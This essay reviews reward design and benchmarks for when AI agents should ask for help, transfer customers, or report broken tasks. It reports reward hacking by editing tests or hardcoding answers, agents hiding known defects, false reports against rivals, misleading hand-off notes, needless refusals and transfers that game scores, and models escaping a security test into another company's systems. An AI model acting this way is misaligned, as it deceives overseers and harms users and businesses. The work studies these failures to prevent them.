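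Shaikh proves that if the signals are independent of each other given whether the attempt will succeed, the best policy is always a threshold on B, though the threshold can rise or fall during the task. Another theorem concerns *calibration*, the match between estimated chances and actual success rates. For a single decision made with the formula above, the expected extra loss from misjudging B is at most D times the average gap between the estimated chance and the true one. Shaikh also proves that this limit roughly halves when developers collect four times as many past attempts.

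In the refund example, suppose the agent estimates its chance of being right at 95% when it is really 70%. It acts alone, and its expected loss is 9, compared with 2.5 if it had asked. The difference of 6.5 is within the theorem's limit of 30 × 0.25 = 7.5. If the agent instead estimates 70% when its chance is really 95%, it asks needlessly, which adds only 1 to its expected loss. With the busy manager, whose answers cost 6, overconfidence adds only 1.5, while needless doubt adds 6.

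In Shaikh's simulation, making 30% of failing attempts look like successes lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 85.7%. The junior also asked for help less often, in 37% of tasks instead of 47%. Shaikh then tested two real models on 257 programming tasks. Handing a task over partway reached about 75% accuracy with 30% less generated text than letting the junior finish before deciding whether to hand it over. That test used one fixed threshold and didn't check whether worse calibration raised costs.

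Shaikh concludes that better calibration helps more than a cleverer decision rule. The theorem doesn't quite establish this, because it gives an upper bound on the loss from poor calibration but doesn't show how much better calibration would reduce that loss. In the simulation, a poor rule led to large losses even when the estimates were exactly right. Still, calibration is probably the harder problem in practice. Pathak and Krishna found that their models' stated confidence carried no information about whether the models were right, and they recommend basing the decision to ask on measured accuracy instead.

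### Never asking, and asking too often

Many tests give 1 for a finished task and 0 for anything else. If asking a person for help ends the attempt, it scores the same as failing. A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, so the agent scores highest by never asking.

The opposite error is to treat the person's time as free, which rewards the agent for asking whenever the answer improves the result at all. An agent that gets 94% of refunds right should not consult a manager whose answer raises this to 95%, because the improvement is worth 0.3 and the manager's time costs 1. If the developer leaves out that cost, the agent asks anyway and the shop loses 0.7 on each question.

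Developers can choose a score between these extremes. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a model gets a fixed reward for stopping, after which the system refuses the request or passes it on. This reward sets a cut-off, like the flat reward for transfers in the refund example. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the model does best to stop whenever its chance of being right is below the reward for stopping.

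*Abstain-R1* (2026) reports training experiments that rewarded a model for declining unanswerable questions and explaining what was missing. With no penalty for declining answerable questions, the model declined many more of them, and its accuracy on them dropped sharply. A penalty of 0.5 reduced the problem, and a penalty of 1 reduced it further while the model stayed good at spotting unanswerable questions. This is decent evidence that models stop unnecessarily when they aren't penalized for it, although declining a question, unlike asking a person for help, doesn't take up anybody's time.

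One version of the robot assistant in *PACT* (2026) scores 1 for rightly going ahead without asking, 1 − c for a needed question, −c for a needless one, and −1 for failing to ask when it should have, where c is the penalty for asking. If n is the chance that a question is needed, asking scores n − c on average and going ahead scores 1 − 2n. Asking therefore scores higher on average when n is above (1 + c)/3, which is 40% if c is 0.2. Even if c is 0, n has to be above a third, because a needless question scores 0 when going ahead would have scored 1. The designers also limit the number of questions per day.

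The reward in *When and What to Ask* (2026) encourages asking, because every training question lacks some details. A model loses 2.0 for answering too early and 0.8 for a clarifying question that covers none of the missing details, and gains up to 1.0 for one that covers them all. Even a model that can't identify what is missing therefore does better to ask than to answer.

A reward for good questions can't help a model that never asks any. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a reward based on how informative each question turns out to be, which gives no signal for attempts without questions. An agent that never asks is like the orchestrators that settled into working alone, and may need some other incentive to start.

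A reward for asking should also depend on when the agent asks. *AgentAbstain* (2026) points out that an agent may find the reason to stop only while using its tools, and that it often can't undo an important action. The shop's agent shouldn't get the same reward for asking about a bank account after sending the money as it would for asking beforehand.

### A test with planted gaps

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, built a test that agents can rarely pass without asking for help. They took 300 software and database tasks from two existing tests, and human experts planted three to five *blockers* in each. About 42% of the blockers are missing facts. For example, a task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races without defining "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are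 contradictions. The experts had to ensure that an agent couldn't look up or guess the answers. The team kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without help and at least one model came close to 90% with all the answers supplied.

The agent has a tool for asking questions of a human, who is simulated by a language model. If a question targets a blocker, the tool returns the answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Most blockers become visible only while the agent is working. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the database blockers when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

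Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. It combines *precision*, the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, with *recall*, the share of blockers that the agent resolves:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A good Ask-F1 score requires both precision and recall to be reasonably high. An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

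However, the formula doesn't account for how bad a failure is. Suppose a task has five blockers. One agent asks two questions, both relevant, and scores 57%. Another asks 15 questions and resolves all five blockers, but scores 50%, even though only the second agent can finish the task. Ask-F1 doesn't include D or a, which determine whether finishing the task is worth ten wasted questions.

The table gives the share of tasks that each model passed in at least one of three attempts.

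| Model | Database, all answers supplied | Database, must ask | Software, all answers supplied | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task on average, though each task had nearly four blockers. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but most didn't address a blocker. Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed a problem and continued anyway. The team classed 20 of its database failures as pursuing the wrong goal or making up information, and in 8 of these it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong. In a longer ranking of ten models, GPT-5.5 came first, scoring 29% across all tasks and 32% on software tasks. These models are all older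 than the leading models of late 2026, so the scores may be well out of date.

A penalty for asking questions can't explain these results, because questions didn't count against the pass rate. Trinh and colleagues blame the usual tests, which supply complete instructions and give a lucky guess the same score as a checked answer. That is plausible, since developing models to do well on such tests would have done little to teach them to ask, but the benchmark results can't confirm it.

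#### Training a model to ask

The team then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. The model earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found, but no reward for solving the task.

This reward favors asking questions. On a task with four blockers, a question that finds a new one earns 0.3 plus 0.25, or 0.55 in total, so asking raises the expected reward if the question has more than about a 15% chance of hitting a blocker. On new tasks, the trained model's precision and recall both improved, which suggests that it had not simply learned to ask about everything. It also solved more tasks. A version trained only on database tasks improved on software tasks too, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller.

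This is good evidence that a reward for asking changes how an agent asks, and that the change carries over to another kind of work. Trinh and colleagues go further and conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone. But every task in training and in the final test contained blockers, so the model may have learned partly that something is always missing, and what kind of question gets an answer. A fair check would include tasks with nothing missing, where the agent should ask no questions. The simulated human also gave a correct answer to every question it accepted, so the experiment couldn't show how the agent would respond to blame for following bad advice.

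### How much human time it takes

*Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) tested AHCE, a system that lets an agent in the video game Minecraft consult an experienced human player when it gets stuck. Ten players each helped with 15 tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe.

On the hard Minecraft tasks, the agent succeeded 10% of the time alone. When players saw a log of its actions and gave advice, it succeeded 68% of the time and used an average of 310 seconds of the player's time. The full system added a language model trained by reinforcement learning to question an outside source and turn the replies into a plan. This system succeeded 82% of the time and used 79 seconds of the player's time. The researchers trained the language model on ordinary question-answering, with no Minecraft tasks.

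Better questions therefore reduced the time people spent helping and made their help more useful, and each change justifies asking more often. Developers can give an agent a reason to make its questions easy to answer by penalizing it for each minute of the person's time, rather than applying a flat penalty per question.

The agent asked for help when its failures in a row exceeded a limit set by the researchers, rather than learning when to ask. For the stone pickaxe, raising the limit from one to three cut the player's share of the total time from nearly 30% to about 10%. Above three, success fell sharply, probably because the agent was more likely to get into trouble it couldn't escape. For a wooden sword, which is easier to make, success stayed at 100% up to a limit of five. The exact numbers come from one game and ten players, but they show why a single limit is awkward. A limit low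 enough for the agent to succeed at hard tasks wastes people's time on easy ones.

### Reporting a broken task

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave agents programming problems with faulty automatic tests that rejected some correct solutions or contained wrong data. An agent could pass these tests by reward hacking, which here meant writing the expected answers directly into its program or editing the tests.

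Gomez varied whether agents had a tool for reporting the problem to an independent authority and whether they had a written policy that prohibited both kinds of cheating. Eight models each made 45 attempts under each of the four combinations. The table shows the share of attempts with reward hacking.

| | No policy | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| No reporting tool | 23.6% | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 5.3% |

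The policy alone reduced reward hacking more than the tool alone, and together they eliminated it in six of the eight models. But Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more often with either one alone, in 28.9% of attempts with the tool and 31.1% with the policy, and fell below its starting rate only with both. Across all models, agents solved 50.6% of problems with neither measure and 52.5% with both, though the margin of error includes a loss of about five percentage points.

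The fall from 23.6% to 5.3% is too large to be chance on these problems, but there were only nine, all from one source. Without either measure, the cheating rate ranged from 2.5% on one problem to 77.5% on another, so a different set could give quite different results. Gomez also left out six models that rarely cheated to begin with. The tool came with instructions that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so even the 15.0% reflects that advice as well as the tool itself.

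Gomez didn't train the models or change how the tests scored them, so a change in rewards doesn't explain the improvement. Many agents already knew about the defects. They raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning in 44% of all attempts, but mentioned one in their submitted answers in only 12%. Agents seem to report some problems they would otherwise leave out when they have a clear place to do so and are told to use it.

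OpenAI wants to change the training reward as well. In July 2026, some of its models broke out of an internal security test and into another company's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the causes. The agents rarely gave up, even though 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. If stopping scores the same as failing, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of success gives continuing a higher expected score, unless the developer also penalizes the extra work or any rule-breaking along the way.

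OpenAI now more widely uses graders that reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification, or stopping safely when necessary. This should help with the first error, in which asking scores the same as failing. The *Abstain-R1* results suggest that it could cause the second error unless the graders also penalize needless stopping.

### Whether warnings should be free

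A warning can be far more valuable than the task it interrupts. Suppose the shop's agent notices that the payment system sometimes refunds a customer twice. Telling the manager takes 1 unit of time and doesn't help with the current case. If the developer penalizes the agent for that time and scores it only on its own refunds, the agent scores best by saying nothing, even though the warning could save the shop money on hundreds of later cases. This is a good reason to exempt reports of danger and broken tasks from the penalty for asking.

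The exemption would also give agents a reason to present ordinary questions as warnings. If a question carries a penalty of 1 and a warning carries none, the agent can find out which account to use by warning the manager that it may be about to pay the wrong person. Real warnings would then be harder to pick out.

In Gomez's experiment, 153 of 154 reports named the real defect, but each agent worked alone and had no rival to harm. Gomez cites research by Ye and Steinhardt in which misaligned agents (those with aims their developers didn't intend) filed false reports to get rid of competitors. Agents could also make up the evidence in a report, so somebody has to check the evidence independently.

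Exempting reports is riskier if a report also ends the task with a good score. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0, and a report that the task is broken 0.5. An agent with a 30% chance of solving a hard task then scores higher on average by reporting it as broken. The developer can prevent this by checking each report and giving 0.5 for a true one and −0.5 for a false one. If the agent sees a 10% chance that the task is broken, reporting scores −0.4 on average, so it keeps working. At 90%, reporting scores 0.4 on average, which is better than attempting a task that is probably impossible.

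This rule works badly for reports of possible danger. If the agent sees a 20% chance that a refund request is fraudulent, a report scores −0.3 on average, so the agent stays silent even though the shop would very much want to know. It would be better to judge the report by the agent's evidence, such as three requests for the same chair, than by whether the fraud was real. But judging evidence takes more of a person's time than checking an outcome.

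The safest exemption probably removes the penalty for a warning and leaves the rest of the score unchanged. The agent would still have to finish the refund if it could, and would bear the same blame if the refund failed, so it couldn't use a warning to avoid a hard case. Gomez's agents could likewise submit a solution after reporting. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reported most often, worked longer on the attempts in which it made a report, so it wasn't using reports to give up early.

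An agent that gains nothing from a warning also has little incentive to learn to give one. To encourage warnings through training, a developer has to reward the well-founded ones, which requires knowing which ones those are. In training, the developer can know this by breaking tasks on purpose, much as Trinh and colleagues planted their blockers. After deployment, somebody at the shop usually has to look into the warning, and the developer has to count that person's time even if the agent isn't penalized for it.

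## Tests that reward handing the task away

A test that scores a request for help as a failure gives agents a reason to avoid people. A test can also give an agent full marks for handing somebody else a case it should have finished itself. The best-documented example of this second error is τ-bench, in which a language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline.

For each task, Yao and colleagues specified the state the company's database should be in when the conversation ends. If the customer is entitled to a refund, this target state includes the refund. If the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a ticket that can't be changed, the target is the database's original state.

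Comparing the final database with this target works well when the target contains a change, because an agent is unlikely to make exactly the right change by accident. But when the target is an unchanged database, an agent can match it in many ways. The table applies the rule to the office chair, assuming the task lists no facts that the agent has to mention.

| What the agent does | Score if a refund is due | Score if no refund is due |
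|---|---|---|
| Issues the refund | 1 | 0 |
| Refuses and explains why | 0 | 1 |
| Transfers the customer to a colleague | 0 | 1 |
| Promises a refund but never issues it | 0 | 1 |
| Never replies | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that no refund is due, and it would settle the case correctly 65% of the time. Transferring the customer scores 0.70 on average and settling the case scores 0.65, so the agent does better by transferring, even if it has all the authority it needs.

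When a refund is due, the same rule has the opposite flaw, because a transfer scores 0 even if the colleague would issue the refund correctly.

### The agent that did nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks were deliberately impossible. They ran an agent that returned only empty replies, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. They argue that in a valid test, an agent should be able to pass a task if and only if it has the skill the task is meant to measure, but the agent that sent empty replies couldn't look up a booking. Like an empty reply, a transfer doesn't change the database, so an agent that immediately transferred every customer should have scored about the same.

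That comparison is out of date. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that five newer models averaged between 86% and 91% across the three domains of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. An agent that did nothing would score far lower on the test as a whole, though doing nothing can still be the best choice in a single case.

Several groups have also repaired the tasks. *SABER* (2025) audits both domains and supplies a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified. The faults included contradictory booking rules and customers who asked to pay with "the credit card" when they had several. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page reports known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and the university's main results now come from *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which excludes them. In March 2026 the benchmark's maintainers released corrected task sets as τ³-bench, and they mark the original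 release by Yao and colleagues as outdated.

Correcting the tasks can't remove the problem entirely, because a realistic airline test needs some customers who ask for forbidden things. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) used a recent version of τ²-bench, in which the correct solution to 24 of the 50 airline tasks still involves no change to the database. Some conversations stopped early because the agents used up a fixed allowance of generated text. With four GPT and Gemini models, these unfinished conversations passed 13% to 39% of the time on airline tasks, compared with 0% to 13% on telecom tasks, where the program checks whether the customer's phone works at the end. A few airline agents may have made the right change before they ran out, but most of the difference probably comes from tasks that an agent can pass by stopping.

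### Transfers that earned full marks

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for mistakes that agents had made in conversations that passed τ-bench. In one, a customer asked to cancel a flight from Philadelphia to LaGuardia and said an earlier representative had told him an agent could help. The rules didn't allow the cancellation, so the agent needed to find the booking and refuse.

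The agent, which ran on Kimi-K2-Thinking, found five bookings under the customer's name and opened three. The third was a trip from Newark to Orlando whose first flight had already landed. The agent mistook this for the Philadelphia trip the customer wanted to cancel and transferred the customer to a human, with a note naming the Orlando booking as the one to cancel. It never opened the right booking or asked the customer to confirm the one it had chosen. Nobody had cancelled anything, so the database matched the target and the agent scored 1.

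Cao and colleagues accept that an agent might reasonably have escalated this request, but a useful escalation would have included the right booking. A real colleague who received this escalation would have had to start again, with a misleading note.

A bad note can do more damage than that. In another conversation, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. The agent, running on GPT-5, looked up her account and saw that she had a regular membership, but transferred her with a note describing her as a Gold member. A colleague who trusted the note would probably have paid compensation that the airline didn't owe. This agent also scored 1, because the test ended before any colleague read the note.

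The test can also penalise an agent for helping. One simulated customer with a family emergency held a ticket that the airline wouldn't cancel or change, and she had said she didn't want a transfer. The agent transferred her anyway. She protested, and the agent eventually offered her a new booking, which the rules allowed. She accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could make the booking. The agent scored 1, but it would have scored 0 if it had made the booking, because the target allowed no changes.

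Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 judge every conversation on six points, including whether the agent followed the rules, described them correctly and respected the customer's wishes. The table shows the share of passes with at least one violation.

| Model | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 56% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 76% | 78% |

These rates cover every kind of violation, not only unneeded transfers. The agent broke a rule in 13 of GPT-5's 32 flagged airline passes. Those 13 include both unneeded transfers and unauthorised offers of compensation. In four passes, the agent left a question unanswered, for example because it transferred the customer first. There were also passes in which the customer agreed to a transfer and the agent never made it.

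The researchers checked all 131 flagged airline passes by hand and agreed with the judge on about 94% of them, which is good evidence that the flagged violations are real. The check provides less evidence about violations the judge missed, and GPT-5 judged its own conversations as well as those of other models, so the gap between the models may be smaller than it looks.

#### Giving in to an angry customer

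An agent may know the rules and still transfer a customer to a human. Wu and colleagues had simulated customers suggest misleading ideas to the agent, such as that an upgrade to business class would solve their problem. One customer wanted compensation for a flight that had already landed. The agent noted in its private reasoning that the rules forbade this and refused. The customer accused it of calling them a liar and demanded a supervisor. The agent reasoned that further argument wouldn't help and transferred the customer.

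If the target for this task was an unchanged database, the transfer met it just as well as a firm refusal would have. It was also safer. If an agent that stays in the conversation has a 10% chance of giving way and making a forbidden change, staying scores 0.9 on average, while transferring scores 1.

Three Gemini models lost just over half of their usual score on airline tasks when customers kept insisting on the misleading idea. Telling the models to expect insistence and defend their reasoning cut the loss to between 16% and 29%.

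Whether the transfer was a mistake depends on whose rules apply. τ-bench's instructions don't allow a transfer just because the customer demands a human, but T-Tech's do. A company could sensibly choose either rule, but a test that checks only the database can't detect when an agent breaks the stricter one.

### Counting only tasks that need a change

Evaluators can avoid this problem by separately scoring tasks whose correct solution changes the database. An agent can't pass these by refusing, stalling or transferring the task.

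Yang and Shi defined such a score when they compared a single agent with a team of three: an orchestrator that talks to the customer, an agent that operates the database, and an agent that advises on policy. Under the official score, the team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and domain that passed their technical checks and tied in the other. They reported no result for the separate score, so their paper doesn't show directly whether it would change the conclusion.

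The retail results are a fair substitute, because 47 of the 50 retail tasks need a change. With the four GPT and Gemini models, the team scored 23 to 55 percentage points below the single agent on retail. On airline, where almost half of the tasks need no change, its results ranged from 3 points above the single agent to 25 below. The conclusion therefore holds where inaction rarely passes, and the airline score may well have made the team look better than it was. (The two domains differ in other ways too, so the whole gap can't be put down to grading.)

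The team was also more passive. In 1,950 conversations with each system, the single agent failed 126 times because it didn't make a required change, and the team failed 268 times for the same reason. On telecom tasks with the small model GPT-5 nano, the team transferred 120 customers to a human and the single agent transferred 79. The team passed 19% of these tasks and the single agent 33%. Nobody had trained either system on these scores, so the extra transfers can't be a learned response to the grading. They may be due to a clumsy division of labour, since the orchestrator couldn't see which database tools existed and only about a quarter of its orders to change something went through as written.

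If developers score only the tasks that need a change, an agent that agrees to every request could do very well, because it loses no points on them for failing to refuse. Developers also need a score for tasks the agent should refuse, and they have to decide how to weigh the two scores against each other.

### Deciding whether a transfer was necessary

A developer can instead ask a judge whether each transfer was needed. In *MM-tau-p²*, Purwar and Choudhary (2026) tested agents that help customers by text or voice, and had a language model count the tasks each agent resolved. They told the model to count a task with a transfer as resolved only if the transfer was absolutely necessary because the solution required an action outside the agent's control. If the agent transferred the task because it couldn't find a solution, the task counted as a failure.

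The distinction is sensible, but the judges couldn't apply it consistently. A common telecom fault was a SIM card locked by its PIN, which only a human could unlock, so a transfer was correct. In one such conversation, the judge counted the task as resolved because the agent had found the cause and transferred the customer appropriately. In a similar conversation with the same instructions, it counted the task as unresolved because a human had to finish it. Purwar and Choudhary then rewrote the instructions to name locked SIM cards as a valid reason for a transfer. This settled two of the disputed cases, but the judge still gave split verdicts in three.

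Pass rates also depended on the judge, and were up to 17 points higher with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.1. GPT-5 accepted most transfers on the grounds that the agent had tried everything it could. This was correct for the locked SIM cards, but GPT-5 also accepted transfers from agents that had given up on problems they could have solved.

If a few standard troubleshooting steps are enough to make a transfer look necessary to a lenient judge like this, an agent trained against it may learn to run through them for show and then transfer the customer. With an inconsistent judge, the agent would learn mostly from noise, and the noise would be worst on hard tasks, which need transfers most often.

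### Loopholes and what it costs to close them

These tests share a few faults that other developers could easily repeat.

1. Nobody grades the person's later work. A developer can continue the test with a simulated colleague, who may not fail as often as a real one. Real results are better evidence, though they may take weeks to arrive. Grading the case note is cheaper and would have caught the false Gold membership, but even an accurate note can go to somebody who is unable to help.

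2. The score leaves out human time. A transfer that takes up twenty minutes of a colleague's day scores the same as a refusal that takes the agent a few seconds. The developer can subtract a charge for each transfer. In the earlier example, where a transfer scored 0.70 and settling the case scored 0.65, any charge above 0.05 is enough. To set the charge properly, the shop has to measure how long its staff spend on these cases.

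3. Only the agent's own violations count. An agent that pays forbidden compensation fails, while an agent whose false note leads a colleague to pay it passes. The developer can charge the agent for violations that its notes or promises caused. Somebody then has to read both halves of the case and decide who was at fault, and a wrong decision punishes an agent for a colleague's carelessness.

4. Cases that the agent passes on drop out of the total. Suppose an agent gets 57 of 60 easy cases right and 20 of 40 hard ones, a success rate of 77%. If it transfers all the hard cases and the developer counts only the ones it kept, its rate rises to 95%, although it has solved fewer cases. Keeping every case in the total prevents this, but the developer must then score the transfers somehow. Counting them all as failures penalises the necessary ones, and counting them all as successes rewards the agent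 for transferring everything. Scoring them individually requires people to label which cases belonged with a human.

The choice of which cases to count can reverse a result. In one supplementary comparison by Yang and Shi, software errors ended 69 of the single agent's 144 conversations. The team of agents scored 16 points higher than the single agent when those conversations counted as failures, but 7 points lower when they were excluded, although the 7-point difference could be chance. Leaving transferred cases out of a score involves the same arithmetic, even though a transfer is not a crash.

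Trinh and colleagues avoided several of these loopholes in HiL-Bench by having the agent keep the task after a person answered its question. This design works for requests for help, but not when the agent has to give up a task because it lacks the authority to finish it.

### Prices that discourage transfers

Vendors that charge for each resolved case have the opposite bias. The table compares Intercom's terms for its agent Fin with a τ-bench task where the right outcome is to change nothing.

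| How the conversation ends | τ-bench score | Intercom's fee |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refuses correctly and the customer leaves | 1 | $0.99 |
| The agent misstates the rules and the customer gives up | 1 | $0.99 |
| The agent transfers the customer because it can't help | 1 | $0 |
| The agent transfers the customer, who asked for a human | 1 | $0 |
| The agent transfers the customer at a step where the buyer's procedure calls for it | 1 | $0.99 |

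In both columns, a customer who gives up counts the same as one who leaves satisfied. But the test gives full marks for every transfer, while the vendor earns nothing from a transfer the buyer hadn't planned. Sierra's terms are broadly similar to Intercom's.

Under such terms, the vendor earns more on average from another answer than from an unplanned transfer, as long as the answer has some chance of ending the conversation. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of getting the chair refund right, and half of the customers who get a wrong result come back to complain while the other half give up. The vendor then collects its fee in 80% of cases, or about $0.79 per case. If the agent instead transfers the customer to a colleague who gets 90% of refunds right, the vendor collects nothing. In the refund model, the shop loses 2 on average when the agent keeps the case and gains 6 when it transfers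 it.

Intercom cancels the fee when a customer returns to the same conversation, which corrects part of this problem. The rule doesn't cover customers who give up for good or, judging by its terms, those who telephone the shop instead.

The vendor earns as much from a planned transfer as from a resolution, so it might even encourage buyers to write more transfers into their procedures, although buyers have a reason to write fewer.

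Buyers can add to the pressure with their own targets. A shop whose agent keeps 75% of cases away from staff might want to reach 80%. It could improve the agent, but making customers ask for a human twice before the agent agrees would probably be quicker. If the shop measured only closed conversations, it would count every discouraged customer as a success, which is a good reason to track repeat contact as well, as T-Tech's team did.

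These terms show the direction of the incentive but not how strongly it affects the agent. A vendor whose agent traps customers in useless conversations will eventually lose the buyer. The incentive probably matters most when the vendor also trains its model on resolution outcomes, as Intercom has done.

A vendor might choose a model partly for its score on a test like τ-bench and then tune it to earn more under prices like these. The test rewards transfers when a refusal would have been enough, while the pricing discourages unplanned transfers even when the customer is owed a refund that only a human can approve. These opposing pressures won't necessarily cancel out where they should.

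A contract could remove much of the bias by paying the vendor the same fee for a necessary transfer as for a resolution. Someone would then have to decide which transfers were necessary, and the vendor would want a more lenient judge than the buyer would. If their judges differed by 17 percentage points, as GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 did in the most extreme comparison by Purwar and Choudhary, the choice of judge would change the vendor's fees by about $1,700 per 10,000 conversations.

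## Working out who caused a failure

A rule that penalizes an agent for the failures it causes works only if a judge can identify those failures. In training, the judge is usually a program or another language model. When it blames the wrong party, the agent's share of the blame differs from the one the developer specified.

Suppose the shop's agent makes a mistake in 20% of refunds. The mistake ruins the refund whether the agent finishes the case itself or passes the mistake on in its notes. The colleague makes no mistakes but doesn't catch the agent's either. The written rule charges the agent in full for every failure it causes, but the judge blames the colleague for 40% of the transferred cases that the agent ruined. For those cases, the agent's real blame share is

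1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.6

If the agent keeps a case, there is nobody else to blame, and it scores 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If it transfers the case, it scores 8 − 0.6 × 4 − 1 = 4.6. The agent does better by transferring, although each transfer takes 1 in the colleague's time and improves nothing. Transferring scores higher whenever the judge wrongly blames the colleague for more than a quarter of the agent's failures. A judge that instead blames the agent for the colleague's mistakes can lead the agent to keep cases it should transfer.

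### Comparing with what would have happened

One way to assign blame is to compare the outcome with what would have happened if one party had acted differently and the others had not. A *difference reward* gives each agent the result of this comparison:

difference reward = value of what happened − value if this agent had acted otherwise

The developer has to choose whether "otherwise" means doing the job properly, taking some standard action, or not being there.

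Suppose the agent leaves the receipt number out of its notes, the colleague doesn't check the customer's record, and the refund goes to the wrong account. This costs the shop 20. If either of them had done their part, the refund would have been right and worth 10. The agent and the colleague therefore each have a difference reward of −20 − 10 = −30. Their blame adds up to 60, although the shop is only 30 worse off.

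The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, divides the loss into shares that add up to the total. Each party's share is the additional loss that its correction prevents, averaged over every order in which the parties could correct their mistakes one at a time. If the agent goes first, its correction prevents a loss of 30 and the colleague's prevents nothing more. If the colleague goes first, the numbers are reversed, so each party's share is 15.

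The two methods also differ when a refund succeeds only if both parties do their part. If both make mistakes, correcting only one changes nothing, so both difference rewards are 0. The Shapley value still assigns 15 to each party, because whichever correction comes second adds 30, and each party's correction comes second in half of the possible orders.

The double charge in the receipt example isn't a problem when training AI agents, because reward points don't have to add up to a fixed total. As with shared credit, splitting the charge would only weaken each agent's incentive to take care. Difference rewards also reduce the effect of luck. If the payment system was down all day, the refund would have failed whatever the agent did, so the agent's difference reward is 0.

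#### Masking a worker

*SHARP*, a training method, applies this idea to a planner that gives subtasks to workers, with one language model playing all the roles. To estimate a worker's credit, the program masks that worker's part of a run and checks whether the final answer is still right. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents this as an approximation to the Shapley value, since trying every combination of agents would take too much computing. In practice, it is a difference reward. Every agent also receives a shared reward for a right answer and a smaller one for valid tool calls.

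The planner's extra credit is the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. A worker that spoils an answer that would otherwise have been right gets −1, but counts as 0 in the planner's average, the same as a worker that made no difference. The planner still loses the shared reward, as in any failed run. But it earns more for a success that depended on a worker than for one it achieved alone.

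This example uses invented weights of 1 for the shared reward and the extra credit, leaves out tool calls, and assumes that a planner without workers gets no extra credit. A planner that answers alone and is right 80% of the time scores 0.8 on average. A planner that relies entirely on a worker who is right 50% of the time averages 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1.0. The planner would therefore score higher by delegating, even to a much less accurate worker. A smaller weight on the extra credit would reduce this bias.

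Assigning credit more precisely seems to help, though not dramatically. On four sets of research questions, the system trained with SHARP averaged 32.6, against 30.8 for its closest rival, which gives every agent the same reward for the final answer. The headline gains of 23.66% over single-agent methods and 14.05% over multi-agent ones are larger because they average over several rivals, some much weaker. The share of harmful workers fell from 5.48% to 4.40%.

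#### Replacing one message

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, object that removing an agent measures the value of its presence, while the developer wants to know the value of a particular message. Removing the agent also changes what every later agent reads. The resulting error is the same for every message the agent might have sent at that point, so it doesn't affect which message looks best. But the error differs from one agent to another, which is a serious fault when the aim is to divide blame between them.

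The C3 method goes back to one message in a run and has the model write several alternatives. The rest of the team then finishes the run a few times from each alternative. Suppose four alternatives lead to success 75%, 50%, 50% and 25% of the time. The first alternative's score is 0.75 minus the average of the other three, or about 0.33.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a team of two agents, in which one plans the solution to a mathematics problem and the other carries it out. With four continuations per alternative, C3's ranking of the alternatives had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking based on 16 continuations. The correlation was 0.29 for a *critic*, a model trained on the same runs to predict how good each message was. Two separate 16-continuation rankings had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 had little room to do better. The team scored 8.28 percentage points higher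 on a standard mathematics test when trained with C3 than when trained with the better of the two rival methods.

This is strong evidence that running the alternatives is better than predicting their results, at least for short jobs. Longer jobs require more computing. A budget of eight runs per task, divided among five decisions, allows fewer than two alternatives per decision. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes reducing the computing needed by building comparisons mostly from answers the system has already generated.

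In principle, a developer could use C3 to judge a decision to delegate by replacing "give this to the subagent" with "do it myself" and running both versions. This would provide a fair comparison, which orchestrator training usually lacks. But the team that Chen and colleagues trained always used both agents, so the experiment doesn't show how C3 would change how much agents delegate.

### When nobody can rerun the case

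The credit C3 assigns is exact, apart from chance differences between runs, only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. Software can meet this condition by storing every message, tool result and routing decision. It can also redraw a random component for each run, which adds noise but no bias. Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee if something relevant is neither stored nor redrawn.

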